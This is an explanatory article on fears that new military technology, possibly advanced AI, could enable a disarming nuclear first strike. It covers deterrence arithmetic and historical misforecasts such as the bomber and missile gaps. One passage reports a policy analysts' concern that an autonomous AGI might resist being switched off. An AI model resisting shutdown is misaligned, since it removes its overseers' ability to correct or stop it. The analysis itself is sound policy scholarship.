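# Fears of a decisive first strike from new military technology, and what they imply for advanced AI

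## First strikes, retaliation and the worry about advanced AI

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack that aims to destroy or disable an enemy's forces before the enemy can use them. Strategists call it a disarming first strike, or sometimes a "splendid" one, when it leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. No state has carried one out against a nuclear power, but governments have feared several times that a new technology would soon let a rival do so. Some analysts now have the same fear about advanced artificial intelligence.

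### Deterrence and what it rests on

A state deters an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Defences can help, but a single nuclear warhead that gets through can wreck a city, so the nuclear powers have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. That threat depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage with the forces that survive a first strike. How much damage is unacceptable depends on the attacking government and what it hopes to win, and outsiders can only guess.

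Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike has to be counterforce, but retaliation can target cities, which are large, hard to protect and impossible to move, so a few surviving warheads can do terrible harm. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 31. Those 31 would still need launchers and someone to give the order to fire, so an attacker might also target nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which a state orders and carries out nuclear use.

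States protect their weapons from a first strike in three usual ways. On land, they put missiles in silos, which are reinforced underground shafts, or on mobile launchers, which are mostly heavy trucks. An attacker has plenty of time to find silos on satellite images, but the concrete protects the missiles, and the attacker must use at least one accurate warhead on each silo. Trucks have no such armour and survive by moving and hiding. Russia deploys its Yars intercontinental missile in both forms.

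Submarines are much easier to hide, since a nuclear-powered boat can stay submerged for months with its missiles on board. Strategists have generally regarded them as the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, although a boat in port is an easy target and a boat at sea is harder to reach with orders. Aircraft are vulnerable on the runway, but they can take off at the first alarm and, unlike missiles, turn back if it proves false. The largest nuclear powers keep a mix, so that an attacker who learned to defeat one kind of basing would still face the others. These choices last for decades. The American Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and Kristensen and Korda report that it will stay in its silos until at least 2050 because its replacement is running years late. The silos that AI might help to attack in the 2040s will therefore have hardly changed.

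A state that worries about its silos can also adopt launch on warning, a policy of launching its retaliation when sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land, so that the attacker hits empty silos. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection and communication use up part of that time, so the leader has only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could lead the state to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

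Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sat on ballistic missiles at high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. High alert makes launch on warning possible but does not prove that a government would do it. China still stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers, but it may have deployed up to 34 and is building an early-warning system. Together, these steps look to Kristensen and Korda like an effort to strengthen its second strike. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that dropping postures of prompt retaliation would lower the risk of miscalculation, and he expects AI-enabled warfare to further reduce the time for human judgment. Kristensen and Korda say the usual assumption is that AI in nuclear command and control mostly does support work, such as predictive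 maintenance and training simulations, and is kept away from launch authority, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

### Two kinds of stability, two kinds of attack

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. It depends on how much a first strike would reduce a side's own losses. Suppose a government expects to lose ten million people if the enemy strikes first, nine million if it strikes first itself, and nobody if both sides hold back. Counting only its own dead, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first reduced its expected losses. If a new counterforce weapon cuts the loss from going first to one million, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, even though neither government has become more aggressive.

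Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side gains much by building more or newer weapons. It can fail even when crisis stability holds. Two states with well-hidden submarines may have no reason to strike in a crisis but still spend heavily on sensors and more submarines, because each fears that its own fleet will one day become detectable.

Pre-emptive and preventive attacks are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground because it believed that Egypt, which had massed troops in Sinai, was about to go to war. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was, but the attack counts as pre-emptive because Israel believed it. A state attacks preventively when it believes the enemy will be stronger later. In June 1981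 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was not about to attack, but Israel's government feared that the reactor would eventually give Iraq a nuclear bomb.

A government needs different evidence for pre-emption than for prevention. Pre-emption depends on signs of an attack in the coming hours or days, such as troop movements or aircraft on alert. For prevention, the government has to forecast years ahead, and AI developers themselves disagree about where the technology is going.

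### Why anyone expects AI to produce such a weapon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary by author, and the differences matter because a system as capable as a typical office worker would raise very different military questions from one more capable than any living scientist.

People expect advanced AI to produce military breakthroughs by doing research. Developing new weapons takes skilled people, who are scarce and slow to train, whereas the owner of a capable program can run as many copies as its computers allow. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Such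 a workforce might find security holes in an enemy's networks faster than the enemy could fix them. It might also speed up AI research and so widen its owner's lead. Kimball cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that "they could be close to automating AI research".

Jim Mitre, who directs work on emerging risks at RAND, a US research organisation, based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd in February 2025. They describe five problems that AGI could create. The first, which bears most directly on first strikes, is that AGI might lead to a "wonder weapon", a new weapon that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that armed forces could adopt AGI at scale, causing a systemic shift in the balance of power and upsetting old contests such as that between hiders and finders. The third is that AGI could coach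 non-experts in making dangerous weapons. The fourth is that an AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as a player in its own right, possibly one that resists being switched off. The fifth is instability, because the race for AGI could bring on a conflict before anyone has built it.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is narrower than the phrase suggests. He imagines a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the victim's ability to strike back by cyber means. The victim would still have its submarines, and Mitre does not explain in his testimony how an attacker would get from there to a disarming strike in the nuclear sense. He presents the cyber strike as a scenario for planners, warns that experts hotly debate the pace of progress, and makes no engineering case that such a weapon is feasible.

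Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, partly supports this worry. He argues that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones, computer vision and sensors in space, gives armed forces a new ability to track and destroy targets that survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. His main illustration is a car insurer's phone app that learns a driver's habits well enough to tell a parent at the wheel from a teenager. The example explains the method well, but the driver has installed the app in return for a discount, and a submarine's crew will not cooperate with tracking in this way.

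### The fear as four claims

Taken apart, the worry that a new weapon will let a rival win with one blow consists of four claims.

1. A technology makes a disarming first strike possible. Its holder could destroy, paralyse or intercept so much of a rival's nuclear force that the remainder could not do unacceptable damage.
2. The lead lasts long enough to matter. The rival cannot copy the technology, or find a counter to it, before the holder has built it in useful numbers, learned to trust it and acted.
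3. The holder would use it, either by striking or by extracting concessions under the threat of a strike.
4. The threatened side may therefore strike first, pre-emptively in a crisis or preventively while the rival is still building.

If the possibility, the lasting lead and the will to use it were all present, the holder would have what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. A person can accept one part of this and doubt another. Bracken takes the threat to mobile targets seriously but holds that no technical advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or come up with something better. Mitre and Predd's second problem is similarly in tension with their first, because the history of military innovation suggests, as Mitre told the senators, that adopting a technology well matters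 more than getting to it first.

A knock-out blow is possible only if the first three claims are all true. Someone who gave each claim even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all three are true at one in eight. But the threatened side might strike first even if the claims are false, provided it believes them and some action looks better to it than waiting. The belief need not be firm, since in the hypothetical case of the new counterforce weapon, a one-in-eight chance of attack was enough to favour striking first.

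Mitre similarly says that perceptions of AGI's feasibility could become as critical as the technology itself. These perceptions are hard to correct, because a government can show off a weapon it has but cannot easily prove that its laboratories are not close to one. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre urges Washington to ask, "What are potential pathways to a wonder weapon?" That is reasonable advice if such a weapon may be possible, but it could also strengthen a worried Beijing planner's belief that the United States is pursuing one. Beliefs of this kind are the starting point for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal which holds that states will deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

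### The setting in late 2026

Governments now have less information for judging each other's nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for on-site inspections, according to NTI, a US nuclear-risk non-profit. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). Russia had offered to keep to the numbers for one more year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*, apparently did not respond before the deadline. When the treaty expired, so did the official data on deployments that it had generated.

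China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Its stockpile is still far smaller than theirs, and Beijing gives this as its reason for refusing three-way reduction talks. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the text contained no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations.

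There has been slightly more progress on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one side's account of a conversation, and Kimball had complained two months earlier that the principle of a "human in the loop" still lacked agreed definitions or any means of enforcement. Even if kept, such a pledge would address only the risk of machines starting wars on their own, and would not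 reassure a government that fears a disarming strike, since a human can order one.

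## What makes a first strike decisive

A surprise attack can go almost exactly to plan and still leave the attacker worse off. The air raids on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on Egypt's airfields in 1967 both caught the defenders by surprise and did enormous damage, but only the raid on Egypt decided the war it started.

### Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian airfields

On 7 December 1941, about 350 Japanese aircraft from six carriers caught the US Pacific Fleet in harbour in Hawaii. They sank or damaged all eight battleships there and killed some 2,400 Americans, while losing 29 aircraft.

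But the fleet's three aircraft carriers were elsewhere that morning, and the pilots left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base almost untouched. Because the harbour is shallow, the US Navy could raise and repair ships that it would have lost in deep water, and six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. Six months later, near Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had launched the raid. Japan's planners had wanted to keep the American fleet away while they seized South-East Asia. They had never expected to disarm the United States, but they hoped it would then prefer a settlement to a long war. The United States fought on, and its shipyards built carriers far faster than Japan could sink them.

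On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields and kept only about a dozen at home. The attack came after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed. Israeli pilots bombed the runways so that Egyptian aircraft could not take off, then destroyed the aircraft on the ground. By most counts, Egypt lost close to 300 of its about 420 combat aircraft that day.

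The raid was decisive even though nearly a third of Egypt's air force survived. Egypt's army was in open desert without air cover, and Israeli tanks attacked it the same morning. The war was over in six days, while the Soviet Union took months to replace most of the lost aircraft. Japan, by contrast, had sunk ships that the United States could repair or replace during a war of nearly four years. Israel's victory did not end its conflict with Egypt and Syria, which launched their own surprise attack in October 1973.

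Israel could tolerate so many survivors because each could do only ordinary damage. If a third of a large nuclear arsenal survived, it could destroy the attacker's cities within the hour, however long the victim needed to rebuild the rest. A nuclear attacker therefore has to come much closer to destroying the whole arsenal.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose the victim has n targets, such as silos or missile trucks, and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, n(1 − p) targets survive. The chance that none survives is pⁿ.

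An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets would leave five on average and have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance per target to 99 per cent, whether through AI-aided tracking or other means, would still leave one on average and give only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each. Having more targets protects the victim because each one is another chance for the attacker to fail. With only 20 targets, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each would destroy them all 36 per cent of the time.

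The obvious remedy is to aim several warheads at each target. The table shows the results if each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target and warheads fail independently.

| Warheads per target | Warheads used on 100 targets | Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 20 | practically nil |
| 2 | 200 | 96% | 4 | 1.7% |
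| 3 | 300 | 99.2% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 400 | 99.84% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 5 | 500 | 99.97% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker can reach such numbers more easily if each of its missiles carries several warheads that it can aim separately, an arrangement known as MIRV. Bunn and Tsipis, writing in 1983 about the uncertainties of a pre-emptive strike, explain that one missile can then strike several of the opponent's missiles, each of which may hold several warheads. For example, a missile with ten warheads, aimed two to a silo, threatens five silos. If each silo holds a missile with three warheads, the attacker uses ten warheads to destroy up to fifteen.

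The number of warheads that land in retaliation can differ from the number of survivors. If each survivor carries w warheads and the attacker's defences stop a fraction q of them, the average number that get through is n(1 − p) × w × (1 − q). In the earlier example, the strike leaves five survivors on average. If each carries four warheads and the attacker's missile defence stops 90 per cent of them, which is generous to the attacker, two warheads land on average and the chance that none lands is about 18 per cent. With one warhead per survivor, that chance would be 61 per cent.

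Submarines make averages like these misleading, because a few of them carry so much of the force. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker destroyed 99 of 100 targets and the one left was a fully loaded submarine, the same defence would let about 20 warheads through.

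### Accuracy, yield and fallout

Against a silo, p depends mostly on how close the warhead lands and how far its destructive effect reaches. Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. If R is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo, and the misses follow a bell curve around the aim point, the chance of destroying it is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

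When R and the CEP are equal, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 per cent. Increasing the bomb's explosive power helps much less, because R grows only with the cube root of that power, so the attacker would need a bomb eight times as powerful to get the same gain. These figures are for warheads that arrive and explode. If one in ten fails to do so, the 94 per cent falls to about 84.

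Two American political scientists have argued since 2006, mainly on the basis of better guidance, that disarming strikes have become far more feasible. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, accept that such a strike by either superpower had become impossible by the mid-1960s, when there were too many targets for the guidance systems of the day. They attribute the change since then to accurate missiles, new sensors and smaller arsenals. Because the technology is widely available, they expect the change to reach other nuclear powers, including Russia, China and Pakistan.

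Some critics replied that if guidance is now so good, conventional bombs could destroy the same targets. Lieber and Press answer that even the largest conventional bombs explode with the force of three to five tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the least powerful American nuclear weapon. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's destructive radius is about four times as large. The larger radius matters when bad weather or jamming reduces accuracy, or when a truck has moved since a sensor last detected it.

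Accuracy may also reduce the number of civilians a strike kills. Nuclear explosions produce the worst fallout when the fireball touches the ground and draws up soil, which comes down as radioactive dust over a wide area. An attacker with an accurate missile can use a smaller warhead and set it off higher. Lieber and Press say this would create virtually no fallout and so vastly reduce deaths. If they are right, a leader who would never have ordered a Cold War strike that killed millions downwind might hesitate less to order a more accurate one.

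The claim is most plausible for a few isolated sites in a small nuclear state. A higher burst puts less pressure on the ground below, so the method works better against soft targets such as parked launchers than against deep silos. Against a large arsenal, the attacker would also need many explosions, some at ports and airfields near cities.

### When failures have a common cause

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent. But Leitenberg (2026) lists reliability, accuracy, bias, fratricide and timing among the constraints on American counterforce weapons, and all of these can make many warheads fail together. Bias is an error that pushes every warhead of a type in the same direction, perhaps because gravity along the wartime route differs slightly from gravity on the test range. Fratricide occurs when the blast and debris from one warhead wreck the next one to arrive, so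 aiming a second warhead at the same silo does not provide an independent second chance. The danger with timing is that the victim will launch on warning.

Correlation of this kind doesn't change the average number of survivors, but it makes both complete success and large-scale failure much more likely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that everything works as designed, in which case each of 100 targets has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed. Otherwise, a shared fault cuts each target's chance of being destroyed to 51 per cent. The average across both cases is still 95 per cent, so the average number of survivors is still five. But the chance of destroying all 100 targets rises from 0.6 per cent to 81 per cent, and there is now a 10 per cent chance that about half the enemy's force survives.

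Correlated failures make a perfect strike more likely because they are concentrated in a few very bad outcomes, leaving the other outcomes free of failures. Adding warheads does not prevent those bad outcomes, since five warheads with the same hidden defect fail as surely as one. If the chance of a fault that spoils the whole attack is one in ten, the attacker cannot reach the 97 per cent in the bottom row of the table, however many warheads it adds.

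Testing does not help much either. A military can learn how often a missile fails by firing single missiles on a range, but this does not show how hundreds would perform together against an enemy trying to stop them. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine, and that testing malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of the real attack. A leader would therefore have to take a figure such as 81 per cent largely on trust.

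### A modelled strike on Russia

The best-known attempt to make these calculations for a real arsenal is *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006). It argued that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China with a first strike. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing such a strike. The American arsenal had improved while Russia's had decayed, and China was modernising at what the paper called a "glacial pace". Blair and Yali (2006) summarise the paper as predicting that global security would deteriorate despite the growth in American strength.

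Lieber and Press modelled a surprise US attack with 2,890 warheads on 799 Russian targets. They assumed that Russia was on normal peacetime alert, with its submarines in port, its bombers crowded onto a few airfields and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. In their scenario, the United States brought its forces to full readiness without Russia noticing, and its warheads arrived before Russia could launch. Under these conditions, even Russia's large arsenal appeared vulnerable to a disarming strike. Lieber and Press claimed only a "reasonable chance of success" for such an attack, and thought an attack on an alerted Russia would probably fail.

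Under the simple formula, the outcome depends heavily on the inputs. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 799 independent targets, each target's chance of surviving must be no more than about one in 7,600. If an attacker spreads 2,890 warheads as evenly as possible and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, about three targets survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 4 per cent. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that no target survives rises to 70 per cent. This rough check leaves out most of what a real exchange model contains, but it suggests that honest analysts could disagree about the outcome because of fairly small differences in their assumptions about how well the weapons work.

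Russian commentators reacted angrily. *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) reports that they called the thesis illogical, methodologically doubtful and irresponsible. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that the argument looked convincing at first, and pointed out that it made a very large claim, the destruction of every Russian strategic launcher.

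In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School challenged the model's assumptions. He wrote that assuming Russia cannot launch in time grants the United States a splendid first strike before the analysis begins. If Russia had the same advantages in the model, only the American submarines at sea would survive. He also argued that no president has a reason to risk a strike in quiet times, when the opportunity may exist. A crisis might provide a reason, but by then Russia would probably have sent submarines to sea and moved some missiles out of garrison.

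Lieber and Press replied that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia was especially unlikely to do so after the German invasion of June 1941. Dispersal might not protect Russia for long, because its submarines rarely patrolled and their crews were losing the skill to evade pursuit. China's force was so small that putting it on alert would hardly have helped. They also corrected Wirtz's claims that their model assumed American weapons would work perfectly and that the attack would use up the arsenal. They had run the model with different levels of accuracy and reliability, and more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would have been available immediately after the attack, with over 1,000 available within days.

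Those corrections are fair, but they do not answer Wirtz's main objection. Changing the accuracy of the warheads does not show whether the Russians would notice the preparations or the launch. A timely warning could also make the strike fail against hundreds of missiles at once. The 2006 result is better read as a finding about a Russia that had let its guard down than as a general measure of American power.

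A later estimate from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was very different. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* (2019) estimates that about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American first strike, and about 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian one. Even at the low end of its range, Russia would be far from disarmed.

In 2006 China had perhaps 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, about 30 of which could reach another continent. Lieber and Press expected the balance to keep shifting in America's favour, but warned that China might respond by building more weapons. China has since built several hundred more, whether or not for that reason. By 2016 Lieber and Press conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation.

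### How much retaliation is enough to deter

Winter-Levy considers it a political question how much damage is unacceptable, and he describes two schools of thought. The prevailing view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The other view, known as damage limitation, has long been US government policy and holds that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, a state's threats may become more credible if it can limit its losses, even if it can never disarm its rival completely.

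Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp and another of the letter-writers, holds the purest version of the academic view. He thinks one accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, because he can hardly imagine a threat to American interests that would justify losing a major city. Wirtz goes further and expects even a remote possibility of retaliation to stop "all but the most risk-acceptant individuals". Wirtz cites a 1986 estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, about 1 per cent of the Soviet strategic arsenal at the time, would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people if aimed at American cities to kill as many as possible.

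In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) think states are unlikely to risk a disarming strike unless they are sure it will succeed. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, put the case for damage limitation to them, arguing that an attack with 300 weapons is extremely different from an attack with five, so a government that could reliably destroy the other 295 would face a different decision.

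Lieber and Press think that history gives little support to the idea that one or two surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Germany risked war in 1914 and lost more than two million people. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had several times its population and output. Japan then lost its overseas possessions, and the United States firebombed more than sixty of its cities. In the 1950s the United States planned an enormous nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent, although its leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation.

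The two world wars are weaker evidence than they look. Many German leaders in 1914 expected a short war, and Japan's leaders hoped for a settlement. They took a risk without knowing how much they would lose, whereas a president considering a nuclear strike would know fairly well what a single warhead does to a city. The American plans of the 1950s are more relevant because the planners had nuclear retaliation in mind, but they never had to carry the plans out. By Lieber and Press's own account, the plans changed once American leaders expected part of the Soviet force to survive and destroy several cities. Deterring them therefore took more than the single surviving weapon Sauer has in mind, but a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a large arsenal would still have left enough weapons to do it.

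How much loss a leader will accept also depends on what happens if he does nothing. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that almost any course is better in peacetime than starting a nuclear war with a superpower, but that a government losing a war may think restraint more dangerous. Sauer's test of what interest could be worth losing a city fits a leader who can leave things as they are, but fits less well in a crisis, when the leader believes the enemy's missiles are coming anyway.

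When John F. Kennedy reviewed his options at the height of the Berlin crisis in 1961, his key question to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Lieber and Press, was whether the United States could still disarm the Soviet Union by surprise without suffering nuclear retaliation. A briefing in September 1963 made clear that it no longer could. Even a favourable answer would not have settled whether to strike, since American leaders had already held back in the years after 1945 when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

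Nikita Lalwani, who formerly directed technology and national security policy at the White House, imagines someone telling a future president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She asks whether the president would believe it and be sure enough to attempt a disarming strike. The president would have no way to test the whole plan in advance.

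## Past fears of a knock-out blow, and how accurate they were

Far more governments have feared a decisive first strike than have planned one. British officials in the 1930s and American officials at three points in the Cold War made written forecasts of how strong the enemy would become and by when. Historians can now compare those forecasts with the enemy's actual strength.

### London and the bomber

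British planners in the 1930s expected Germany to open a war with a "knock-out blow", an air attack on London heavy enough to force a surrender within weeks. Richard Titmuss traces how this forecast grew in *The Expected Attack* (1950), a chapter of the British official history. In 1924 planners assumed that an enemy could drop 100 tons of bombs on London in the first 24 hours. In 1937 the Air Staff estimated that Germany could drop 644 tons a day in 1939, with perhaps 3,500 tons in an all-out attack on the first day. By March 1939 the Air Ministry was allowing for 700 tons a day over the first fortnight.

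Officials estimated casualties by multiplying the expected tons of bombs by 50. The Air Staff had based this number on the First World War, when 16 night raids on London caused about 52 casualties per ton. Titmuss recounts in *The Expected Consequences* that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier came from but still used it. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed 60 days of bombing, with 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. The Home Office then raised the multiplier to 72 because of reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. A committee of psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one.

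German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war and seriously injured another 86,000, according to Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms before the war. In the large cities in 1940 and 1941, each ton of bombs caused 15 to 20 casualties, and most of the injuries were slight. The expected mass panic did not occur. Planners had overestimated casualties but underestimated how many homes a ton of bombs would wreck, so the number of homeless people surprised the authorities.

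Much of the error came from choosing a pessimistic figure at every step. The Germans claimed to have dropped 1,184 tons on London on their heaviest day, about a third of the 3,500 in the forecast. A forecast that is three times too high on both tonnage and casualties per ton is nine times too high on casualties. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) combines the worst official figures into an estimate of more than two million people killed or seriously wounded in two months.

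British intelligence also knew little about what the German air force could do. According to the International Churchill Society, a German air force staff officer thought in 1938 that it could inflict only pinpricks on Britain, since its bombers would have had to fly from Germany. The Blitz became practical only after Germany captured airfields in France and the Low Countries in 1940. Hitler had encouraged the fear in March 1935 by telling two British ministers that his air force already equalled Britain's. This boast caused years of anxiety in London, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. The Royal Air Force also stood to gain from the forecast, because the belief that bombers could not be stopped helped it argue for buying British bombers.

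The government responded with evacuation plans, gas masks, emergency hospital beds and, later in the decade, more money for fighters and radar. Fear of bombing also weighed on British ministers at Munich in September 1938. Historians disagree about how much, since Neville Chamberlain wanted to avoid a war in any case.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In 1954 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later history from the CIA, explains that at a Moscow air display in 1955, the same ten or so M-4 Bison bombers, probably all that existed, flew past the stand in different formations and looked like at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always under repair, the analysts inferred a total of up to 40.

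Forecasts of production rose quickly, then fell. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House note by the president's son, compares two successive estimates. In 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but a year later they expected 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of the propeller-driven Bears in service. The analysts' 1954 forecast for jet bombers, made before the display misled them, was roughly right.

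In March 1956 the analysts wrote that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, so they had relied partly on guesses about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They guessed that Soviet leaders would want a large bomber fleet, as American leaders did. They also listed several ways they might be wrong. One was that the Soviets might shift effort from bombers to missiles, which they did.

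U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields in the summer of 1956. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* claims that the pictures settled the controversy by disproving the US Air Force's belief that the Soviets already had nearly 100 Bison bombers. But the forecast of 400 to 600 bombers dates from the following year. The forecasters were arguing about how many bombers the Soviets would have in the future, which photographs of the existing fleet could not show. Meanwhile the administration sped up production of the B-52, according to Weapons and Warfare, and the United States eventually built almost 750.

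In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In early 1960 the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 (*National Intelligence Estimate*, Office of the Historian). This range hid a disagreement among the agencies, which a CIA official summarised in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

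| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles bought in response, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. These interests probably explain some of the spread, but even the lowest forecast was much too high. In September 1961 the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, according to Weapons and Warfare. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* gives the real number as four.

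The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed with the September figure. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he still thought the Soviet Union probably had about 50 launchers, partly because he reasoned that it must have deployed a missile that had been ready for over 18 months. General Curtis LeMay had argued that the missing missiles were in places the U-2s had not photographed.

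Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the mistaken US estimates on Soviet secrecy, poor collection, biased analysis and deceptive Soviet announcements, along with the real success of the missile tests. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because British analysts made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, though they did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles. A CIA draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The CIA had coordinated the estimates, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

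According to Bird and Bird, the United States reacted to the Soviet successes by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. He learned in office that the United States was ahead, and later approved a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Even four missiles could threaten cities. In the text published by the Office of the Historian, analysts in September 1961 called the Soviet ICBMs a grave threat to some American urban areas but only a limited one to the bombers and missiles that would retaliate. People arguing publicly about the missile gap often failed to distinguish these two dangers.

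### The window of vulnerability

Through much of the 1960s, American forecasters made the opposite mistake, predicting fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a group of outsiders known as Team B to review the agency's evidence. The best-known of its panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

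Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found none, and suggested this might mean that the Soviet Union had deployed one in secret.

The wider fear, which became known as the "window of vulnerability", was that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American land-based missiles in their silos. The United States had 1,054 silos, so an attack with two warheads on each would take 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union's 308 largest missiles, the SS-18s, could carry about 3,000.

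The forecast depended on those warheads being very accurate. The specialist Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents from the period and concluded that the missiles were less accurate than Americans had believed and could not have carried out the predicted attack. In 1983 the CIA itself reported that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976.

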